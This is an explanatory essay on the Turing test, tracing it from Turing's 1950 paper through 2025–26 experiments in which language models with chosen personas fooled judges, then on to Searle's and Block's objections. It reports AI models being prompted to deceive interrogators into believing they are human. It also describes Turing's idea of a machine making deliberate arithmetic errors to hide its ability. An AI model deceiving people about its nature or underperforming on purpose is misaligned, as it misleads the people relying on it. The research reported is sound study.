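# The Turing test as a measure of machine intelligence, and whether clinicians still perceive patients better than machines

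## What is the Turing test, and what does it mean to perceive a patient?

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to say which is the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. Some doctors argue that a machine could pass the test and still be unfit to care for patients unaided, because a clinician also sees, hears, touches and smells the person in the room and picks up what that person feels. Their argument is partly about what the test leaves out and partly a factual claim about how well clinicians perceive patients compared with machines. The evidence on that factual claim shifted during 2026.

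### The imitation game

Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" and, within a paragraph, replaced it with a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions came from common usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd.

In its first version, the game has three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must decide which is the man. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks how long his hair is, for example, he can invent a woman's haircut. B tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but this helps little because A can also claim to be the woman.

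Then a machine takes A's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as with the man and the woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring, though some of Turing's readers have called it a red herring. If interrogators pick the wrong player in, say, 40 per cent of games between a man and a woman, then on Copeland's reading a machine does well when they go wrong in about 40 per cent of its games too.

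Read literally, the substitution has a machine pretending to be a woman and competing against a real woman. But a man plays B a few pages later. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of A and B in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a test specifically of impersonating women. The version that became standard sets a machine against a person of either sex.

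Gonçalves takes the shifting conditions as a sign that Turing was conducting a thought experiment and never meant to set out a laboratory protocol. He adds that Turing disqualified machines specially prepared for the game, so nobody had yet run a true Turing test. This reading has some support, since Turing said he was asking about imaginable computers, whatever the machines of 1950 could do. Yet Turing also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes that line as rhetoric, but people who have since tried the experiment can fairly cite it.

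The machine is allowed to mislead the judge. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would give it away. He also accepted that a machine might lose because it did something worth calling thinking that was very unlike what a person does, so he treated success as evidence of thought but drew no conclusion from failure.

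### Why the players type

Turing wanted the answers typed so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. Ideally, the players would use a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends text down a wire to another room. His deeper reason for typing was that the new question draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Even if engineers could one day make artificial skin indistinguishable from the real thing, he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may brag about their charms or strength as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration.

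The rules keep the interrogator from seeing the players, touching them or hearing their voices. Turing did not mention smell, but separate rooms joined by a wire rule that out too. The design is meant to remove the senses, so it would be odd to criticize Turing for leaving them out.

The wire also prevents the machine from seeing the interrogator, but the machine does not need to, because everything relevant to the game arrives as text. In a medical consultation, the machine would instead ask most of the questions, and the patient's body is usually the reason for the conversation.

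Turing considered machines with senses. He guessed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions, and that a machine could play the game satisfactorily with far less storage, "at any rate against a blind man". When he sketched a machine that would learn as a child does, he conceded that it might have no eyes, and cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as proof that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. On the last page he recommended trying two ways to begin building such machines. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to buy the best available sense organs and teach the machine to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them.

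### The forecast for the year 2000

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the interrogator could still do better than chance. Researchers today usually measure the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, and Turing's prediction amounts to a win rate of at least 30 per cent.

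Many later accounts treat Turing's prediction as the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the two. A tester can adjust the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges, and the test could be a good one even if the prediction was badly wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on the subject points out that Turing never fixed the test's duration or the number of games. His readers have scored it in at least three ways: some use the 30 per cent from the prediction, some require the machine to beat chance by winning more than 50 per cent of games, and others take their baseline from the man-woman game.

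The same result can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. A machine with a win rate of 35 per cent passes by the forecast and fails by the standard of chance. Whether it passes by the man-woman baseline depends on how often men fool interrogators, which has to be measured. A report that a machine has "passed the Turing test" therefore means little without the scoring rule and the length of the games. This applies to the statement in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) that large language models now enable machines to pass. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce language; many now also take in images, sound and video.

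### The 1952 broadcast

Turing discussed the test on BBC radio two years after his original paper, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who led the conversation (*Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). In the version Turing described there, a jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges repeatedly, sometimes dealing with a man and sometimes with a machine. The machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of the jury falls for the pretence.

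In this version, each juror questions one hidden player at a time. The judge in the 1950 game knows that exactly one of the two players is a machine and has to choose between them, but a juror questioning a single player can answer "machine" every time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Turing recognized the risk that jurors might do this without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

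He was also more cautious about dates. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he told listeners that it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. His earlier forecast of fifty years was for an easier test, fooling three average judges in ten for five minutes, which helps explain the difference. He still separated mind from body, remarking in the broadcast that nobody interested in thinking cares whether the brain has the consistency of cold porridge.

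### What a clinician has to go on

Doctors care about the consistency of organs and much else that can't be sent by teleprinter. A clinician learns about a patient from what the patient says, what the clinician observes, the physical examination and test results.

A seventy-year-old woman tells her family doctor that she has been short of breath for a week and now sleeps propped up on three pillows. Doctors call this account the history. While she talks, the doctor notices, without asking, that she stops for air in the middle of sentences and has left her shoes unlaced over swollen feet. The doctor then does a physical examination, which means inspecting, feeling, tapping and listening to the body. A thumb pressed into her shin leaves a dent, and the doctor hears fine crackles at the base of both lungs through the stethoscope. These findings suggest heart failure, a condition in which the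 heart pumps too poorly for the body's needs and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. A blood test and an ultrasound scan of the heart confirm it.

The patient's words and her blood result would pass through Turing's text link with little loss. Her swollen feet and the crackles would get through only if somebody first noticed them and typed them in. She might report some of this herself, but people get used to their own symptoms, and a woman whose ankles have swollen slowly over a month may not think the swelling is worth mentioning.

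The four sources overlap. If the same patient says in a flat voice, glancing at her daughter, that she is coping well at home, her words belong to the history, while her tone and glance belong to observation. Her tone and glance are nonverbal cues, which are things a patient conveys without words, by tone of voice, posture, facial expression or the effort of breathing. Observation also includes smell. Some people with dangerously uncontrolled diabetes have fruity-smelling breath, which a doctor may notice before any laboratory results come back.

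### Detecting, interpreting, acting

To perceive a patient, in the sense that matters for the doctors' argument, is to detect a sign by sight, hearing, touch or smell and to understand what it means for that person's health or feelings. Somebody must then act on it for the patient to benefit, and care can fail at any of these three steps.

Suppose a man on a hospital ward is breathing 28 times a minute, well above the normal rate for an adult at rest. A nurse busy with the next bed may not notice, which is a failure of detection. A colleague may count the breaths correctly and attribute the fast breathing to anxiety when the cause is a spreading infection. Or she may suspect the infection, write it in the notes and not call a doctor. The man is equally badly off in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A sensor under the mattress could fix the first problem but not the third.

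The distinction between detection and interpretation matters when comparing clinicians with machines. A camera that counts breaths more accurately than a nurse is better at detection, but its accuracy doesn't show whether any software attached to it can tell anxiety from infection. Conversely, experienced clinicians sometimes report a gut feeling that something is wrong before they can state the reasons. In such cases the interpretation seems to come first, and the clinician may never work out which signs prompted it.

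### How much a sign is worth

Detection is the easiest of the three steps to measure, and medicine has standard terms for it. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease in whom the sign is found, and specificity is the share of people without the disease in whom it is not.

Imagine 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 with a cough from some other cause. A doctor listens to all 200 chests and hears crackles in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. (The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.) The sensitivity of crackles is 40 per cent. Their specificity is 90 per cent, because 90 of the 100 patients without pneumonia had none. The likelihood ratio combines the two figures:

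likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4

Crackles are thus four times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. To use this ratio, a doctor starts with the odds of pneumonia before the examination. If one coughing patient in five has pneumonia, the odds are 1 to 4. Hearing crackles multiplies them by 4, which makes the odds even and raises the probability from 20 to 50 per cent.

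The doctor learns much less when the sign is absent. The likelihood ratio for an absent sign is one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity, which here is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67. It lowers the probability of disease only from 20 to about 14 per cent, so a sign can be well worth finding but nearly useless for ruling a disease out.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the observer as well as the sign. A careless listener will miss crackles that a careful one hears, and a digital stethoscope with software will have its own sensitivity and specificity, so doctors and machines can be compared on the same scale. Both numbers are necessary, because a listener who reported crackles in every chest would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent but a specificity of zero. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the report would not change the odds of disease. Likewise, the verdicts of Turing's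 juror who answers "machine" every time do not help distinguish machines from people.

Whole consultations are harder to score than single signs because no two patients are alike. Medical schools therefore use patient actors, who are trained to present a set illness in the same way each time. In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of timed encounters, many of them with patient actors. Examiners use scoring lists to mark whether each candidate asked about chest pain, for example, explained the plan or responded to the patient's distress. Because every candidate meets the same case, researchers can put an AI system through the same consultations as a group of doctors and compare the marks. The method is limited as a test of perception because an actor can wince, gasp for breath or stare at the floor, but cannot produce a heart murmur, a fever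 or the smell of ketones on request.

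## Have machines passed the Turing test?

### From PARRY to Eugene Goostman

In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, wrote one of the first simulated patients, a computer program called PARRY that typed the replies of a man with paranoid delusions. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype. Colby's team then sent transcripts to other psychiatrists, who identified the program about as often as they would have by guessing. A paranoid patient may dodge a question, take offence at it or return to an old grievance, so a psychiatrist could attribute the program's misunderstandings to the illness. The teletype also prevented the interviewers from seeing a patient's face or hearing a patient's voice.

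The best-known program of the period, ELIZA, played the therapist. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote it in the mid-1960s to look for patterns in what the user typed and turn them into a question or a stock phrase. A user who mentioned her mother might get a question about her family. People still credited the program with understanding, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that Colby set out to test whether judges could tell PARRY from a patient, but Weizenbaum objected when others treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's game.

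Chatbots competed from 1991 to 2019 for the Loebner Prize, which the businessman Hugh Loebner paid for. The best entrant each year won a bronze medal. A program that fooled half the judges in the three-player game would have won a silver medal and $25,000, and one that passed a version also requiring a robot body would have won a gold medal and $100,000. No program won either medal, according to Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Biever (2023) reported in *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* that the contest stopped because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

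In 2014, at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death, a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of the judges, and the organisers announced that it had passed. They had mistaken Turing's forecast of 30 per cent for a pass mark, and Goostman's score was still well below chance. Its developers had also given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which, as Temtsin and colleagues note, may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. PARRY's simulated illness had likewise given its judges a reason to excuse its limitations.

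Large language models did much better, at first in an easier form of the game with one judge and one hidden player. Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and co-workers reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 model for a person in 54 per cent of such games and its GPT-4o model in 77 per cent. But these judges had nobody to compare the machine with, and they could mistake it for a person simply by calling nearly everyone human.

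### The three-player test at San Diego

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to the harder, three-party form. They first posted their results in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a longer version on 19 May 2026. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays volunteers to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge was trying to identify.

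The judge had a split screen with two chats, one with a person and one with a machine, and up to five minutes to question both before choosing which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages, so a typical judge had very little text to go on.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions each. The plain set explained that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The second set added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after testing five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, with the plain instructions, and a version of ELIZA.

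| Machine | Wins with students | Wins with Prolific workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 21.6% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges were trying. A machine would win half its games if it imitated people perfectly, but also if bored judges guessed at random. These judges identified ELIZA correctly about three times in four, so most of them were trying. Some who mistook it for a person said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

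The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36 to 73 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own. Jones and Bergen do not think the prompt undermines the pass, because every program needs some instruction and a language model with none would identify itself as an AI. That is a reasonable defence, though it means that what passed was a model combined with a persona the two researchers had chosen.

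### How strong is 185 wins out of 254?

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 games against Prolific workers and 74 against students, or 185 of 254. If every judge had guessed, it would have won about 127, give or take chance variation with a standard deviation of

√(254 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.0 games.

GPT-4.5 won 185 games, 58 more than expected by chance, a difference of a little over seven standard deviations. If each game were a fair coin toss, the probability of 185 or more wins would be roughly one in ten trillion by an exact binomial test. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 67 to 78 per cent. The judges therefore did worse than guessing, usually identifying GPT-4.5 as the human instead of the real person.

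The coin-toss calculation assumes that the games are independent, but repeated games by one judge may not be. A judge who takes every typing error as proof that a player is human can fall for the same trick each time, so four games from that judge carry less information than one game from each of four judges. Jones and Bergen avoided most of this problem because no judge met the persona version of GPT-4.5 more than once. Some dependence remains because the human players served in several rounds, and one unusually stiff student could have lost to the machine twice. But even if the 254 games carried only as much information as 60 independent ones, a win rate of 73 per cent would still be about three and a half standard deviations above chance.

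The journal version adds a test with a fixed fifteen-minute length. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it with the same persona. In this test, 205 new Prolific workers played 396 games. GPT-5 won 89 of 150, or 59 per cent, which is only just distinguishable from 50 per cent after correction for multiple comparisons. LLaMa won 84 of 151 and ELIZA 16 of 95.

GPT-5's lower score doesn't show what effect the extra ten minutes had, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa allows a better comparison because it was tested at both lengths. Among Prolific workers, it won 65 per cent of the short games and 56 per cent of the long ones. More time may have helped the judges, but with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of nine points or more about one time in nine.

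Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for getting a chatbot to ignore its instructions, but few did. Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, did no better than the rest. Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists, reward correct answers or let judges practise with feedback, so a trained interrogator might still be able to tell these machines from people.

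### A machine that interrogators caught 36 times in 37

Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reported the opposite result in a 2025 paper, which they revised in August 2026. To follow Turing's text as closely as possible, they set no time limit. The players sat in separate rooms on campus, and each played only one game, in one role, which avoids the problem of repeated judges. The interrogators identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

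The team also ran the original man-woman game 37 times. The interrogators were right in only 16 games, so the men won 57 per cent of the time. On Copeland's reading of Turing, a machine has to match that figure, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 3 per cent. With so few games, the men's true rate could be 50 per cent, in which case the man-woman baseline would be about the same as the standard of chance.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other researchers' machines passed because of short time limits. In their own study, games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average and man-woman games lasted 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. But they found no significant link between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right. This is weak evidence either way, because interrogators gave only one wrong answer in the machine games, which made a link hard to detect. The fifteen-minute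 games at San Diego are a better test of the idea, and the machines still passed in those.

The choice of machine is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed in San Diego, and Temtsin and colleagues chose it over GPT-4 partly because it was cheaper. They also told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, whereas the San Diego persona used slang. In San Diego, GPT-4o with plain instructions lost nearly four in five games even with a five-minute limit, so GPT-4-Turbo's heavy defeat is hardly surprising. Later evidence counts against Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their result may extend to other language models.

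### Finnish judges and old friends

The machines that passed in San Diego were all tested in English, which gives models the most text to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it has far less written material and its everyday spoken form differs sharply from the formal language. They preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance. In May 2026, 36 people played online against ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit.

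Each judge sent a question to a person and to the model, read both answers, and repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own persona instructions. They gave it the description of the game that the human players had received, and added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out for themselves how to seem human.

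Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarise such results with an identification ratio, which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 at the level of chance:

(17 − 16) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.03

The model passed by their criterion, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But there were so few judges that the test could have missed a real ability to identify the machine. Excluding undecided verdicts, the judges were right 52 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 68 per cent. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but everyone was also answering another judge's questions during that time, and the median judge asked only five questions.

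Language misled the Finnish judges more than anything else. When they relied on style, they were wrong much more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model wrote it fluently. They did somewhat better when they looked for a personal history or probed known weaknesses of chatbots. Looking for signs that the player had a body and a physical location gave them no advantage, but judges tried this in only 14 exchanges, and an earlier game among rock climbers suggests the opposite. In that game, a language model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

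A judge who doesn't know the players can compare them only with people in general, so a harder version of the game tests whether a machine can pass for someone the judge knows. Wellyanto and colleagues call this the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same person, then decides which is genuine. The three discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules bar questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", because the answer would immediately reveal the real person.

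The team built a system to impersonate one of its members from ten years of private messages, and recruited 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. In 10 rounds, a friend and the machine both pretended to be the author, and the judges chose the machine in 7. In another 20 rounds, the machine competed against the real author, and the judges chose the author in 13. Neither result differs reliably from chance. In the second set of rounds, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent, so the experiment shows how to run such a test but doesn't establish whether a machine has passed it.

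### Tests with pictures

None of these games tests vision. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested both language and vision in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then asked 1,916 human judges whether each answer came from a person or a machine, in a total of 72,191 tests. Half the answers were human. Most of the judges saw a finished answer and could not ask questions, so these tests are further from Turing's game than the ones in San Diego and Christchurch.

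The three language tasks, for both people and machines, were to caption a photograph, give the first word that came to mind after a cue, and hold a conversation. The vision tasks were to name the main colour of an image, name three things in it, and look at it. For the last task, a tracker recorded people's eye movements, and the machines produced a sequence of points where a person might look. The preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* gives the judges' scores for each task.

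| Task | Human answers that judges called human | Machine answers that judges called machine |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% |
| Three objects | 53% | 63% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% |

The average of the two columns measures how well judges could tell people from machines, with 50 per cent meaning that they could not. Judges did almost equally well on the language tasks (53 to 57 per cent) and the vision tasks (56 to 58 per cent), but they made different mistakes. In the language tasks they leaned towards answering "human" and took more than half of the machines' answers for human ones. With colours and objects they leaned towards "machine", so they identified more of the machines but also mistook nearly half the people for machines.

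The eye-movement scores need more cautious interpretation. As a check, Zhang and colleagues showed judges eye movements recorded on one picture but laid over a different one. The judges did no better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine had produced them, though they noticed something wrong 82 per cent of the time when the gaze stayed on one random spot. People seem to have little idea what normal gaze looks like, so a machine can pass this task without imitating it very closely.

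Simple software could often tell machine answers from human ones where human judges struggled. A standard classifier, trained on labelled examples, correctly identified 90 per cent of the human answers and 72 per cent of the machine answers in the object task, and about 80 per cent of each for eye movements. The human judges did better than the classifier only on colour.

Imitating human vision is also different from seeing accurately. If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake imitates them well, while one that correctly reports a dog may be identified as a machine. Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to imitate people had little to do with ordinary measures of accuracy, so a hospital can't use their vision results to judge whether a system would notice a patient's swollen ankles.

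They also ran a live three-player version on a phone app, where judges could ask whatever they liked. The judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, sometimes because its replies identified it as an AI. In 188 further trials with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards had been switched off, the judges made some mistakes, but fewer as the conversation went on. Judges who struggle with a transcript may do much better when they can ask questions themselves.

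By October 2026, machines had also been tested by video call. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a trial by Tavus, a San Francisco company whose Griffin-Lite system generates a moving, speaking person from a single photograph. After one minute, 26 of 54 people (48 per cent) thought they had been talking to a human, compared with 2.4 per cent for the company's previous system. This is a large advance in imitating a face and voice, but each caller spoke to one party for one minute and had no real person to compare it with.

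### Which version have they passed?

Machines have clearly passed one version of the test, the standard typed game, in which a judge without special training questions a person and a machine side by side for five or fifteen minutes. They pass when they have been given a suitable character to play. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, a recent paper on how to compare the three, also treats the original test as passed.

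The choice of scoring rule matters less for GPT-4.5 than it did for Goostman. With its persona, GPT-4.5 beats both the forecast and the standard of chance. Its 73 per cent is also above the 57 per cent that men achieved in Christchurch, although nobody has yet run the man-woman game and a current model with the same judges. The forecast now looks very easy to meet. GPT-4.5 met it even with plain instructions, and ELIZA, with rules from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific workers.

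Nobody has shown that a machine can pass as human through hours of questioning by practised experts with money at stake. Such a test would be closer to the game Turing had in mind in 1952, in which no questions were barred. There is too little evidence from close friends to draw a conclusion, and a minute on video is a much easier test than a long conversation.

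## Does passing the test show that a machine is intelligent?

Someone who hears that GPT-4.5 beat real people at seeming human could draw any of four conclusions. The machine may be intelligent, meaning that it can think or reason. It may understand the words it reads and writes. It may be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that machine. Or it may only be able to pass for a person in a typed conversation. These are separate claims, since a newborn baby is presumably conscious but understands no language, and an impostor can pass for a surgeon at a dinner party without knowing how to operate. Philosophers have argued mainly about the first three claims, while the experiments mainly measured the fourth.

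### Can a conversation reveal a mind?

Turing answered nine objections in his 1950 paper. Some people held that God gives souls only to humans, and he replied that they were setting a limit on God's power. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing said that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of an instruction at once. Others cited Kurt Gödel's theorem and related results in logic, including one of Turing's own, which imply that any given computer must fail on certain questions. Turing answered that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.

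Those objections concern whether a machine could ever think. The objection from consciousness is a stronger challenge to the test because it would apply even to a machine that passed. Turing took it from a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. As an objection to the test, his argument has two premises: thinking requires feeling and self-awareness, and typed answers can't show whether a machine has either. If both are true, passing the test doesn't show that a machine thinks.

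Turing replied that if only inner experience counts as proof, as the second premise requires, each person can be sure only of their own mind, because nobody can feel another person's thoughts. People avoid endless argument about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing wanted to judge machines on the same kind of evidence as people. He imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers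 like these.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two further ideas in Jefferson's lecture, that a mind needs self-awareness and that it needs desires and emotions. Turing could accept both requirements and still hold that a machine might meet them.

His reply is strong against anyone who demands certainty, since nobody can be certain about other people either, but it is weaker against someone who asks only for good evidence. Other people behave as we do, but they also have brains like ours, and they learned the word "pain" partly by being in pain. A language model learned it from an enormous amount of text in which people describe pain, so it would write convincingly about pain whether or not it felt anything.

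The San Diego games add almost nothing on this point. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges asked about things like opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in half of the games. But the machines that passed were playing a persona, so whatever they wrote about their lives was invented and can't count as testimony about what a machine feels.

### The Chinese room

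The American philosopher John Searle turned the argument towards understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and hands back the characters it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. His argument runs:

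1. A computer running a program does what the man does, which is to handle symbols according to rules about their shapes.
2. The man can follow the rules perfectly without understanding any Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding, and neither is passing the test.

According to the systems reply, it doesn't matter that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. The system as a whole may understand Chinese. We don't expect a single brain cell to understand English either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which character meant "hamburger".

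That answer relies on the man's own report, which he gives in English. If someone asks him in Chinese what goes in a hamburger, he replies sensibly. Defenders of the systems reply conclude that memorising the rules may have given him a second set of abilities that he can't access through his first language. Searle thought this absurd. The example is so unlike anything people have experienced that intuition is a poor guide to it, and the argument is at best inconclusive.

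Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program shut off from the world lacks understanding. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it connects the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man would not know that they came from a camera. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already agreed that running a program is not enough for understanding. If the robot reply is right, understanding depends on contact with things as well as words, and the judge cannot check for that contact over Turing's wire.

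In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) gave up on refuting Searle, whose central assumption he found "too woolly to argue against". But he explained the disagreement well by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because the germ that causes a cold is hidden and he may not have it. A man who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour can't be faking fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency means. Searle thinks understanding can be faked like a cold, while people who trust the test think it is like fluency.

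Whether passing the test shows understanding depends on what understanding is. If it means responding appropriately to whatever comes up, the San Diego results are evidence that the machines understood small talk. If it also requires something that never appears in the answers, no typed test could detect it, however long or hard.

### Aunt Bertha's table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass the test, although Block thought nobody who knew how it worked could call it intelligent. He limits the test to an hour. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a vast team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. To keep that side's replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

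When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth, and it does nothing but repeat this process for the whole hour.

This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers, as well as on whether they are sensible. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius only to people who don't know his method.

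Block estimated that the table would hold about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He started with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He then supposed that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ possible conversations.

A five-minute game needs a smaller table. Suppose that the judge sends only four messages of one sentence each, and that the machine stores a single reply for every point the conversation could reach. The table must then cover

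(10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰

different sequences of messages. The sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, so the programmers would have to store a thousand replies on each one.

Drew McDermott made a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He allowed the judge up to 500 characters a turn, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and found about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. He gave a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ for an hour with fifty exchanges, though 367 × 50 is 18,350, so the exponent should be higher. By comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ in the smallest units physicists use.

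Block was not troubled by such numbers, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. He is right that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could build it. But physics helps an experimenter judge whether a particular machine that has passed the test might be working from a table.

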